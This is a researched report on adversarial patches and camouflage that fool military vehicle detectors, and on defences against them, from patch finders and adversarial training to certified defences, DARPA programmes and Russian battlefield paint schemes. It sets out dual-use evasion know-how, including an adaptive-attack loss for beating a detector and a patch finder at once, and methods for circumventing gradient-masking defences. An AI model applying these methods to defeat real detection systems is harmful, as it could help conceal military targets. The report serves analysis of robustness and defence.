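Suppose a detector finds 60% of ordinary trucks but only 30% of trucks with a patch, and a second model detects 70% of patches. If the two models' misses are independent, together they find 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 79% of the patched trucks, so the patch makes a truck easier to find than the 60% for ordinary trucks. The patch also suggests that someone thought the truck worth hiding, which may help an analyst choose between it and a hundred civilian trucks. Bold patterns, such as the zebra stripes on Russian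 trucks, can give a person the same clue.

False alarms could make a patch finder much less useful. In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) trained a small classifier on 500 images with patches and 500 without, and it told the two kinds apart with about 90% accuracy. But the test images were also split evenly between the two kinds. If one reconnaissance image in a thousand contains a patch and the classifier is wrong equally often on both kinds, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real patch. Van Etten's F1 scores do penalise false alarms, but he too calculated them on images to which he had added patches, so they don't show how many false alarms a finder would raise where patches are rare.

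### Published patches as training data

Van Etten's first patch finder depended on the published patches. He didn't need to know which detector they were designed to fool, or to collect examples from a battlefield. An army searching for trucks needs only a picture of the pattern, so publishing a finished pattern helps the searching army, even if it is the publisher's rival.

Other researchers now publish patches for this purpose. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) cites two benchmark collections released to encourage work on defences. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues used 13 published attacks to make 94 types of patch, which they added to photographs of people and everyday scenes. They released the resulting 94,000 images and found that training on them raised the average precision of existing defences by about 15%.

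Publishing the method is different, because anyone can use it to compute patterns that no finder has been trained on. Van Etten's results suggest that a finder trained on some of a program's patterns can often detect new ones from the same program. The finder's average F1 was 0.75 on the ten patches it had trained on. On the 14 new patches it was 0.64, or 0.73 without the two black-and-white ones. All 24 came from the same code and the same photographs, so a rival laboratory's patches might escape detection more often.

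Publishing a finder helps the side that hides. With a copy of it, an attacker can compute a pattern against both models at once:

L = L(detector) + λ·L(finder)

L(detector) is the score for the truck, L(finder) is the score for the patch, and λ sets their relative weight. This is an adaptive attack, meaning it is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks could substantially bypass the defences they tested, although defences with complex or partly random models were harder to bypass.

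Zhu and colleagues tried to make patches that escape detection without using the finder's score. Their program builds a patch from up to ten small rectangles and penalises both its total area and its difference from the original image. In one example, their classifier gave a 67% probability of tampering for a Leuven-style patch and 24% for their own, and both patches hid the person from Faster R-CNN. But the program computes a separate patch for each photograph, and the researchers did not print any.

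### Rust, camouflage scores and ordinary paint

Natural-looking patterns could be harder for both people and patch detectors to notice. Muted colours had made TNO's patch much less effective in 2020, so researchers looked for ways to blend in that would weaken a patch less.

In *Rust-Style Patch*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made patches that resemble rust and placed them on the parts of an object that most influenced the detector. They measured concealment with the structural similarity index, which is 1 when two images are identical.

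| Patch's share of the object | Similarity to the original | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 0.985 | 7.7% |
| 10.2% | 0.917 | 61.5% |
| 13.5% | 0.913 | 95.7% |
| 40.0% | 0.812 | 97.1% |

Between 10.2% and 13.5%, the attack gained 34 percentage points with almost no loss of similarity. But the similarity index compares images and doesn't test whether a person notices the patch. A small patch also tends to score well because it leaves most of the image unchanged.

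The same method succeeded in 78.2% of overhead images. Printed versions succeeded 70.6% of the time indoors and 65.3% outdoors, but only 22.0% of the time without adjustments for physical conditions. The more reliable patch was again more visible, as the adjustments lowered similarity from 0.889 to 0.858.

In *Camouflaged Adversarial Patch Attack on Object Detector*, Kim, Yang and Oh (2023) of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development used measures that armies apply to ordinary camouflage. They attacked YOLOv5 by adding patches to pictures of army tanks. In the abstract they claim more realistic patches with "competitive performance", a phrase that leaves unclear how much the added realism weakened the attack.

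*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) shows that textures with no limits on their appearance were highly effective against vehicle detectors, while textures that would be practical to apply were less so. Changing the vehicle's shape as well recovered most of the lost effectiveness, but this is less convenient than paint alone because the owner has to attach something to the vehicle.

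In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested their patterns on human observers. Their method, UYE, starts with a texture that matches the surroundings and then changes it to draw a vision model's attention away from the vehicle. A separate network rewards textures that look natural. The researchers trained this network on 5,000 ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, after checking that GPT-4o's average ratings of seven kinds of pattern agreed closely with those of 20 volunteers. The table compares UYE with FCA, the whole-car texture from the Chinese military academy. Lower detection scores and higher naturalness scores are better.

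| Texture | YOLOv8, simulator | Naturalness, simulator | YOLOv8, toy truck | GroundingDINO, toy truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 0.556 | 5.2 | 0.739 | 0.922 |
| Matched to surroundings only | 0.452 | 5.6 | 0.898 | 0.864 |
| FCA | 0.212 | 4.0 | 0.775 | 0.731 |
| UYE | 0.218 | 5.9 | 0.838 | 0.802 |

In the simulator, UYE hid the vehicle about as well as FCA and looked more natural, with volunteers giving it 6.0 and FCA 3.7. On the toy truck, however, YOLOv8 scored higher with UYE than with ordinary paint. UYE reduced the score of the other detector, GroundingDINO, but less than FCA did. The paper describes these results as showing robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the YOLOv8 figures.

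The simulator results also show that, within a single method, a more natural look weakens the attack. With no penalty for appearance, YOLOv8's score was 0.124 and naturalness was 3.8. The chosen settings raised these to 0.218 and 5.9. Removing the requirement to stay close to the background texture and rewarding naturalness more strongly gave 0.380 and 6.4.

"Natural" in this study means that the paint looks ordinary, not that the vehicle is hard to see. One example given to GPT-4o was a purple bus with a naturalness score of 10. An observer may see such a bus without finding it suspicious. Ordinary-looking paint could be enough for someone avoiding suspicion in a city, but an army hiding a truck in a field needs people to overlook the truck.

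### Fitting a vehicle to its surroundings

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, comes closer to this aim. The team used an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs. One version copies the colours and textures immediately around the vehicle. Another copies something common in the wider scene, such as trees around a car park, so that a vehicle wouldn't need repainting each time it moved.

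On aerial photographs of New Zealand, patterns that imitate their surroundings reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision from 98.3% to 18.3% with the first version and 27.5% with the second. Patterns computed on Faster R-CNN also reduced YOLOv8's average precision from 95.4% to 19.3%, averaged over both versions.

The team asked participants which of three methods best matched the reference area. Participants chose the new method in 53.1% of cases for the first version and 85.3% for the second. They didn't have to search for a vehicle, so the study doesn't show whether an analyst would have missed one. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) criticises most earlier work for relying on observers' subjective judgements. A timed search would be more informative for an army, and Xie and colleagues mention average detection time as an established measure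 of camouflage.

The generator also makes a new surface for each photograph, and Shrestha and colleagues had found that a single decal for all views worked much worse than separate ones. The Army-funded team acknowledges that its method doesn't model 3D shape, materials or changes of viewpoint. When the team projected the patterns onto 3D-printed models, the detector's confidence clearly dropped, but a projector can change the pattern for each photograph.

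In digital images, the trade-off between fooling machines and fooling people has eased considerably since TNO's muted sheet. For real vehicles, the evidence suggests that other limitations have replaced much of that trade-off. A pattern can now match its surroundings and still deceive a detector, but it may work only in one place or from one angle, or lose its effect when printed.

### Patch finders against newer patterns

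Researchers have tested patch finders against some newer patterns, mostly on people. The collection by Zheng and colleagues includes patches that look like dogs and cartoons. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding such patches to training data, because a finder trained only on noisy patches hasn't learned to recognize natural-looking ones. Many researchers had assumed that these patches escape detection because they lack the fine, noisy detail of older ones. If Zheng and colleagues are right, publishing natural-looking patches would help finders detect those too.

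Small targets are another problem. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test of NAPGuard, which located patches most accurately in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. Its average precision was 99% on the pedestrian photographs its training data came from, but between 43% and 58% on four other collections. It often missed patches or drew boxes that were too small. Van Etten's near-perfect first result may therefore be a poor guide to how a finder would perform on images from a different camera.

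The main experiments with UYE and with the Army-funded image editing don't include a patch finder. Both methods change the vehicle's whole surface, so there is no patch edge to detect, and a finder trained on square patches might miss them. An army could train a finder on examples of the new textures, but the more these resemble ordinary paint, rust or foliage, the more harmless vehicles it is likely to flag.

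## DARPA's open tools for defending vision models

Published attacks can be turned into defences other than patch finders. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to find defences that would hold against many kinds of attack. The programme's main tools were released for free. A later programme, SABER, sends teams to attack military vehicles and drones in field exercises, and much of its work requires security clearance.

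### What GARD released

DARPA started from a growing suspicion among researchers that building good defences "may prove significantly more difficult than designing new attacks", as quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019). Existing defences worked against the attacks they were designed to stop but failed against others. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the programme manager, Hava Siegelmann, compared the defence she wanted to an immune system, which remembers one attack and responds better to the next.

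GARD had three objectives: a theory of what makes a model defensible, working defences tested in varied settings, and a platform for evaluating those defences. Work began with image models and was to extend to video, audio and systems with several sensors. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams, and Intel described its part as a four-year project.

In December 2021, DARPA announced four free resources produced by researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google (DARPA, 2021).

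| Resource | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Armory | A test platform that runs known attacks against a defended model in set scenarios, so that others can repeat the test |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | A software library of attacks and defences, begun outside GARD |
| APRICOT | A collection of photographed patches for testing detectors against physical attacks |
| Self-Study | "Test dummies": defences with known flaws, on which researchers can practise finding faults |

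Any military can download all four tools. An army can run the attacks in ART against its own detector, then retrain the detector on the failures. A camouflage designer can use the same attacks to compute a pattern, much as the Canberra team built its aircraft patch on an open-source library. The tools are more useful to the detector's owner, who can test the real model.

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD by then, defended the release by comparing it with cryptography, where methods improved because anyone could try to break them. The comparison is good but incomplete. A cryptographer can safely publish a cipher because its strength rests on a secret key, which the user can change in a moment. A detector's closest equivalent to a key is its weights. Replacing them requires retraining, and an attacker may not need them if a pattern computed on a similar model also works on the detector.

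### Adversarial training and its price

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's weights to reduce its errors on a set of photographs. Adversarial training adds an attack to every round. With w for the weights, x for a photograph, p for a pattern and y for the correct boxes, the task is

min over w of E{ max over p of L(w; x with p, y) }

The program first holds the weights fixed and searches for the pattern that increases the error L the most. It then holds the pattern fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. If the search takes 20 steps, each round needs about 20 extra passes through the detector.

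The result of adversarial training depends on how good the search for adversarial examples is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues point out that a model trained against a weak attack will not resist a strong one. They found that many defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

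In RAND's radar experiment, retraining removed almost all of the reflectors' effect, but the reflectors were in the same place on every vehicle. An opponent who knew about the retraining would probably move them.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) that a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing to train as an ordinary one. At the lower figure, an army that normally retrains its detector in ten hours on one graphics card would need about six weeks, or a hundred cards to finish in ten hours. Six weeks may be too long for an army that has to respond to new disguises during a war.

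Robust models are also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Some of the clues a model learns are useful but easy for an attacker to exploit, and a robust model ignores them. Raff and colleagues calculate how much accuracy is worth giving up. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and q the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that none affects the robust one. If all errors are equally costly, the two models break even when

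z = q·A

If an undefended model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies against building one.

Armies have more reason to pay. Suppose that missing a disguised missile launcher costs k times as much as an ordinary error. The break-even loss under the same assumptions is then

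z = k·q·A / (1 − q + k·q)

For k = 5 and the same 1% of attacks, an army could accept a loss of 4.6 percentage points instead of 0.95. If k were still 5 but 10% of the inputs were attacks, it could accept 34 points. These figures overstate the acceptable loss because they assume the robust model resists every attack, which no real model does. For k = 1 and 1% of attacks, an army could accept only about half the loss if the model stopped half of the attacks.

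The opponent also chooses q. In peacetime q is close to zero, so a robust detector scores worse than a standard one in every exercise and looks like a waste of money. Once trucks with printed patterns appear at the front, q may rise within weeks. An army could train a robust detector in advance and hold it in reserve, but it would have to guess which patterns to train against.

### Finding the patch and covering it

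The patch finder from IQT Labs raises an alarm when it detects a patch. *Segment and Complete* (2021) describes a defence that goes further by covering the patch and running an ordinary detector on the rest of the image.

The first part is a network that marks every pixel it classifies as belonging to a patch. Its designers trained it on attacks aimed at the network itself. The marking will still have holes and stray pixels, and a few uncovered parts of a patch might be enough to fool the detector, so a second step completes the shape. The completed shape is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the marking differs from the true patch at few enough pixels, a count called the Hamming distance.

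Suppose a square patch measures 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 in all. The network marks 9,000 of these correctly, misses 1,000 and wrongly marks 200 pixels outside the patch, so its marking differs from the true patch by 1,200 pixels. If the program covers every 100-by-100 square that differs from the marking by at most 1,500 pixels, it covers the true patch completely, because the patch is one of those squares.

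This blacks out little of the surroundings. Any square the program covers differs from the marking by at most 1,500 pixels, and the marking differs from the true patch by 1,200, so the square differs from the true patch by at most 2,700. Sliding a square sideways by one pixel changes 200 pixels, so the covered area can extend at most 13 pixels beyond the patch on any side.

*Segment and Complete* reports tests on everyday photographs from COCO and on satellite images from xView, which RAND also used for one of its detectors. According to its abstract, the method does not reduce performance on clean images and is more robust than other defences, even under strong adaptive attacks. The abstract also reports that the method works on patch shapes and attacks not in the training data and significantly reduces the success of printed patches.

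The guarantee applies only once the network has roughly located the patch. An attacker will therefore try to make the network miss the patch, and the proof does not rule that out.

Blacking out the pattern also works only if enough of the vehicle remains visible. When the program blacks out a patterned sheet on a truck's roof, the cab, sides and wheels still show. But if the pattern covers the entire truck, blacking it out hides the truck as well. The operator might still notice a truck-shaped hole in the picture, but the detector would no longer find the truck.

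### Proving that a patch cannot hide an object

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. ObjectSeeker is a certified defence for object detectors that works without locating the patch. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs the detector, then does the same with the other side. A patch that lies entirely on one side of a line is absent from one of these two pictures. If the detector finds an object in that picture, ObjectSeeker can report it even though the patch hid it in the full image.

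If a truck is 100 pixels long and a sheet 20 pixels wide covers its middle, with a line at each edge of the sheet, then blacking out the sheet and everything to its right leaves the left-hand 40 pixels of the truck. If the detector recognises a truck from that part, no design printed on the sheet can hide it, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence, because the design is blacked out.

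To prove that a sheet of this size can't hide the truck from any position, the program has to repeat the check for every place the sheet could lie. The middle is the hardest, at least with vertical lines, because a sheet at one end would leave 80 unbroken pixels visible. A larger sheet weakens the guarantee, since one 60 pixels wide in the middle would leave only 20 pixels of truck on either side. If a truck fails the check, the program may still be able to recognize it, but the owner has no proof of that.

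The method needs a lot of computing. With 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, the detector processes 120 extra pictures for each original. A computer that handles 30 images a second would take four seconds to process one. That may be acceptable for analyzing satellite images on the ground, but not for a drone that steers by its camera. Accepting detections from so many pictures also creates more chances for false alarms, since half a shed may look like half a truck. The proof covers only attacks that hide objects, so an attacker can still use a patch to create false boxes.

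The proof also doesn't apply to camouflage over the whole vehicle, because the pattern covers every part of it. Certified defences in general have this weakness, since they protect only against attacks that fit their designers' assumptions. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also mentions successful attacks on certified defences, including one by Ghiasi and colleagues.

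### How thirteen defences failed

Most defences are supported by experiments rather than proofs, and such experiments have often been unreliable. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting attacked images. It adds that Athalye, who helped make the turtle, and others then got past seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, having found that those seven only appeared robust.

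Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team chose thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and broke all of them, although almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, shows what can go wrong. Each layer of a neural network passes on a list of numbers. This defence keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 1 and a layer produces 3.1, 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2. The layer passes on 3.1, 0, 0, 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second number to 3.2, the layer passes on 0, 3.2, 0, 0 instead. The gradient describes smooth changes and doesn't capture such a jump, so it misleads an attacker who follows it.

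The model still makes mistakes, however. The defence has only removed the usual means of finding them, and attackers have others:

- They can try many slightly different images, record the model's scores and work out the general direction from those.
- If one step in a defence blocks the gradient, they can run the real step forwards but calculate the gradient through a smooth imitation of it. A patch remover contains such a step, because it makes a yes-or-no decision about each pixel.
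- If a defence makes random changes to each image, they can average the gradient over many runs, as Athalye and colleagues averaged over many viewpoints for their turtle.

All of these techniques were already public. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the original researchers had applied them badly. Some had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't reliably correspond to success, so even a perfect search would have failed. In complicated defences, attacking one or two components was often enough. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

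An attacker can take an ordinary picture of another class and compute an image that produces similar signals inside the network. Methods that check those signals for tampering then have little evidence to detect.

Most of the thirteen defenses gave no extra protection once Tramèr and colleagues attacked them properly. The researchers didn't try to reduce every model's accuracy to zero, and they say some of the ideas may still have merit. They sent their results to the designers, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

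The study concerned classifiers, and the attackers mostly had full knowledge of the model, so it doesn't directly show that defences against printed patches on detectors will fail. But Zheng and colleagues tested such defences in 2025, and adaptive attacks substantially bypassed them too.

### What an untested defence is worth

All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed. If a share f of all such defences would fail under a good attack, the chance that thirteen chosen at random would all fail is f¹³, which is below 5% when f is under 79%. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so 79% is only a rough guide, but it still suggests that a designer's own test is weak evidence that a defence works.

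An army that keeps its defence secret must rely mainly on tests by its own engineers. They know how the defence is meant to work, which makes it harder for them to think of ways around it. The designers of the thirteen defences were specialists who wanted to pass peer review, yet they missed flaws that Tramèr's team found with standard tools. The team could find these flaws because every designer had published the code or supplied it on request. A military defence that no outsider has tested may therefore be weaker than its owner believes.

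Secrecy does make an attack harder. Tramèr's team attacked models they could inspect in full, while an opposing army may have only a wrecked drone or nothing at all. A flawed defence could survive a whole war if the enemy never learned enough to exploit it. But its owner couldn't distinguish it from a strong defence, and might go on trusting it after the enemy had captured a copy.

Publishing the method and keeping the trained model secret would be a compromise. Outsiders could attack a version trained on public images, while the army used one trained on its own images. The rival would still get the method and a list of its flaws. Alternatively, the army can hire people to attack its defence in private. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack worked on all thirteen defences and that each needed an attack designed by hand, so the army would have to pay skilled people rather than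 rely on Armory alone.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Little has changed since. *Laundering AI Authority*, from May 2026, concludes that no defence for deployed multimodal systems, which handle both images and text, yet combines practical robustness, proof and scalability. Adversarial training still holds up best in experiments. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) likewise lists it among the few defences that keep any advantage under adaptive attack, but calls the performance poor.

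*Laundering AI Authority* describes three limits of adversarial training. It scales badly to larger models, it lowers accuracy on clean images, and protection against one kind of attack doesn't extend to others. A detector trained to withstand faint noise may still fail against a patch. PBCAT, from 2025, is meant to reduce this last problem for detectors by training them with physical attacks in mind.

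The first limit matters more as developers build detectors on large pretrained models. An army could make a small YOLO model robust using 100 times the usual training compute. It probably couldn't do the same for a model that already took months to train, so it would have to add a defence around the model or adapt only part of it. These large models are often public, so an attacker can also practise on something close to the target.

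In the toy-truck test by Xie and colleagues, the FCA and UYE textures lowered the score of GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description, but not that of the older-style YOLOv8. A test on one toy truck is too small to show which design is more robust, and detectors that use language may still be harder to fool in some respects because they have learned from far more varied pictures.

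In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the US share RAND's view that academic attacks on AI may fail in real situations and that someone with access to the computers often has easier ways to do damage. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written to advise the US Air Force, also ranked cyber access as the most likely risk. But according to the report, camouflage and deception would remain possible even against a well-protected network. It recommended that the Air Force attack its own systems and use the results for adversarial training.

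A skilled attacker may therefore defeat the defences an army has in 2026, though attacks may also fail in bad weather. DARPA's *SABER* programme page describes the risks to AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

### SABER's attacks on real vehicles

DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 to find out whether published attacks work on military systems in realistic conditions. According to the call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), laboratory results might mislead because researchers usually have the model's weights and complete control over the images. A patch in a field has to work despite glare, weather, movement and the angle of the camera. DARPA therefore treats published results as an upper limit on what an attack can do.

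SABER will build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team may combine printed patterns and other physical changes with hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the attack works through the AI, so taking over a vehicle's steering directly doesn't count. The team gets no passwords or model weights in advance. The programme lasts 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises.

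| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Self-driving ground vehicle | Self-flying drone with rotors |
| Task | Reach a destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Expected sensors | Camera, thermal camera, GPS, lidar, radar | Camera, perhaps a thermal camera |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions that succeed |

The drone is probably the better target for a printed pattern, because it has no radar or lidar to fall back on.

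DARPA scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (a·P + b·T + c·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and equal weights, R is 2.0.

DARPA wants R to rise by 40% over each exercise, which here means reaching 2.8. The team could do that by cutting T to 0.2 and C to 0.27 without slowing the vehicle any further. R is a sensible way to score an attack that soldiers would have to prepare in the field, but a rise in R alone won't show that the vehicles are more vulnerable than anyone thought. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, his slides as programme manager, Bastian (2025) calls 1/R a stand-in for security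 risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become more effective and the risk rises.

DARPA expected work to start in November 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February. HigherGov's contract database entry *HR001126CE029* lists an award to Lockheed Martin in the same month, worth up to $4.7 million. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

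### What SABER keeps closed

GARD published its tools so that others could improve them. SABER has published its aims, schedule and scoring formula, but DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) restricts almost everything else. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance or higher, and DARPA must approve any paper before submission. Even the guide explaining what is classified goes only to eligible organisations that ask for it.

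The difference makes sense, because everyone who uses a general method benefits from hearing about its flaws, while publishing a flaw in one American drone mostly helps people who want to defeat that drone, at least until its makers fix it. The red team will share what it finds with the developers, but DARPA says SABER itself "is not interested in defense", so the developers have to do the repairs themselves.

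According to the same FAQ, ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones are "certainly within scope". SABER's toolkit could therefore serve as a weapon as well as a test, which gives DARPA another reason to keep it from rivals. The toolkit also gives the United States attacks that have been tested on real vehicles, which open papers don't provide.

Secrecy also hurts the American side, because outside researchers can't check whether the red team's attacks were strong. A drone that survives the exercise may have faced only weak attacks, as the thirteen defences did. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes repeated exercises that add new techniques as they emerge, which should help. A rival has to work from the open literature or run its own trials. If SABER's teams find that printed patterns rarely work outdoors, DARPA may want to keep that secret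 too, because a rival that knew might stop spending money on them.

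## Russian tyres and zebra stripes against Ukrainian drones

During the war in Ukraine, Russian forces have twice changed the appearance of valuable equipment in ways that may interfere with machine vision. In 2023 they laid car tyres on the wings of bombers, and from late May 2026 they painted supply trucks with black-and-white stripes and swirls. Neither disguise requires any computation, and observers disagree about how well they work.

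### Tyres on the bombers

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS bomber with tyres on its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border (The Aviationist, *Satellite Imagery Shows Russian Tu-95 Bomber Covered With Car Tires*, 3 September 2023). Later images showed tyres on at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*.

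In *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, Cotovio and Mezzofiore wrote that CNN couldn't verify what the tyres were for. Experts told them that the tyres might give some protection against drones and make the aircraft harder to see. Ukrinform's *Russia covering aircraft with car tires will unlikely protect them from drones* quotes Francisco Serra-Martins, a drone maker, from the CNN report. He thought that tyres might reduce an aircraft's heat signature but that it would still be visible to infrared cameras.

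The War Zone thought the most likely purpose was to confuse cruise missiles. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land, and first used it that way on 23 August. A Ukrainian official said that the missile uses satellite navigation to reach the right area, then an infrared camera to match the target to a stored picture. Cruder drones had attacked Engels-2 before, and Russia had not put out tyres in response. But the missile's reported range of about 250 miles was too short to reach the base without modification.

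A missile that matches pictures works differently from a trained object detector. One common way to compare a stored picture b with the camera's view a is to calculate their correlation:

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)² )

The sums run over all pixels, and ā and b̄ are the average brightness of each picture. Suppose a row of four pixels in the stored picture crosses the ground, the wing and the ground again, with brightness 2, 8, 8, 2. If the wing is bare, the camera records the same values and r = 1. If tyres make half the wing as dark as the ground, the camera records 2, 8, 2, 2 and r falls to 0.58. Missiles of this type generally abandon the attack if they can't find a match, so a missile that requires an r of at least 0.8 would not attack the bomber.

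The remedy also differs, because a picture-matching missile needs only a new stored picture that shows the tyres, not retraining. Ground crews can then move the tyres, and they have to take them off before each flight anyway. The War Zone also points out that tyres burn well, so a small drone that hit a covered aircraft could start a bigger fire.

### What Schuyler Moore said about tyres

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, brought up tyres at a think-tank event in Washington on 13 September 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she describes an analyst looking for a plane from above and says that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

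Moore called this a "classic unclassified example". She didn't mention Russia, a particular model or a test result. She probably had the Russian bombers in mind, because the tyres were well known and the host had just been talking about Russian tactics. But she spoke only about the effect of tyres on models, not about Russia's reasons for using them. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) nevertheless presented her remark as official confirmation of the site's own theory. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) went further, saying that senior Central Command officials had confirmed that the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles, which goes well beyond the transcript.

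Moore's main concern was how long it takes to update a model. If retraining takes six months, she said, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day and break the model again. She wanted the soldiers who use a model to be able to label new pictures and retrain it themselves. About 100 companies had offered software for this, and Central Command had chosen five to test with five groups of users the following month. The users would get no help from the companies' engineers and would grade the software on ease of use.

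The host, Gregory Allen, cited his colleague Kate Bondar's view that models for Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics do. This describes what an army needs and isn't evidence that Ukraine retrains its models weekly.

### Stripes on the supply trucks

By 29 May 2026, Ukrainian channels had published pictures of a Russian KamAZ truck in a "zebra" pattern, according to the earliest dated post about the striped trucks that Libertad Digital reproduces. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified two patterns on KamAZ and Ural heavy trucks, fairly straight stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. This could matter because the uncovered tyres in Liang and colleagues' simulations helped detectors recognise a camouflaged car.

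The trucks carried supplies on roads that Ukraine had begun to attack heavily. According to RFE/RL, Ukrainian drones were striking vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian report based on The Telegraph, says that mid-range strikes quadrupled between February and May. It adds that Tochnyi, a group that tracks the war through open sources, counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May.

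One of the main weapons was the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone that costs about $6,000, according to RFE/RL. Its software can flag possible targets. An operator then selects one, and the drone flies into it. Lrytas reports that the developers trained the software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, and that the drone communicates through Starlink satellites, which makes it harder to jam.

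Russian bloggers presented the paint as a defence against these drones. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes one who called it an attempt to confuse the drones' guidance. James Patton Rogers, a drone specialist at Cornell University, considered it "almost certainly" an attempt to complicate targeting. This reading is reasonable because the paint makes a truck easier for people to see, but it comes from bloggers and outside experts, not from a Russian order or a named designer.

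### Why unfamiliar paint can fool a detector

Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution". This means they are unlike anything in the model's training data. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explained that a model learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with a label. For Russian vehicles, he expects these to include forest green and the "Z" symbol of the invasion.

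A much simplified detector shows what can go wrong. It adds up points for each feature and converts the total s into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose the detector starts from −1.5, then adds 1.5 for a truck-like outline, 1.2 for dark green paint and 1.0 for dark, round wheels. An ordinary Russian truck totals 2.2 and scores 0.90. Stripes across the body and wheels remove the points for colour and wheels, which leaves a total of 0 and a score of 0.50. If the detector needs 0.6 to report a truck, it will miss this one, even though the Russians have never seen the detector.

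The stripes also add features of their own, and their effect on the total is a matter of luck. They might take away another half point and lower the score to 0.38, or add half a point and raise it to 0.62. A computed pattern removes this luck, at least on the designer's own model and others that respond similarly. It might take away three points and leave a score of 0.05.

| | Computed pattern | Unfamiliar paint |
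|---|---|---|
| What the designer needs | A detector to compute it on | A guess about what is missing from the training data |
| How it lowers the score | Adds features that count against "truck" | Hides the features that count towards "truck" |
| Detectors it may fool | Those that respond like the designer's model | Those trained without similar-looking vehicles |
| Accuracy of the paintwork | Small errors in colour or detail can weaken it | Rough brushwork may be enough |
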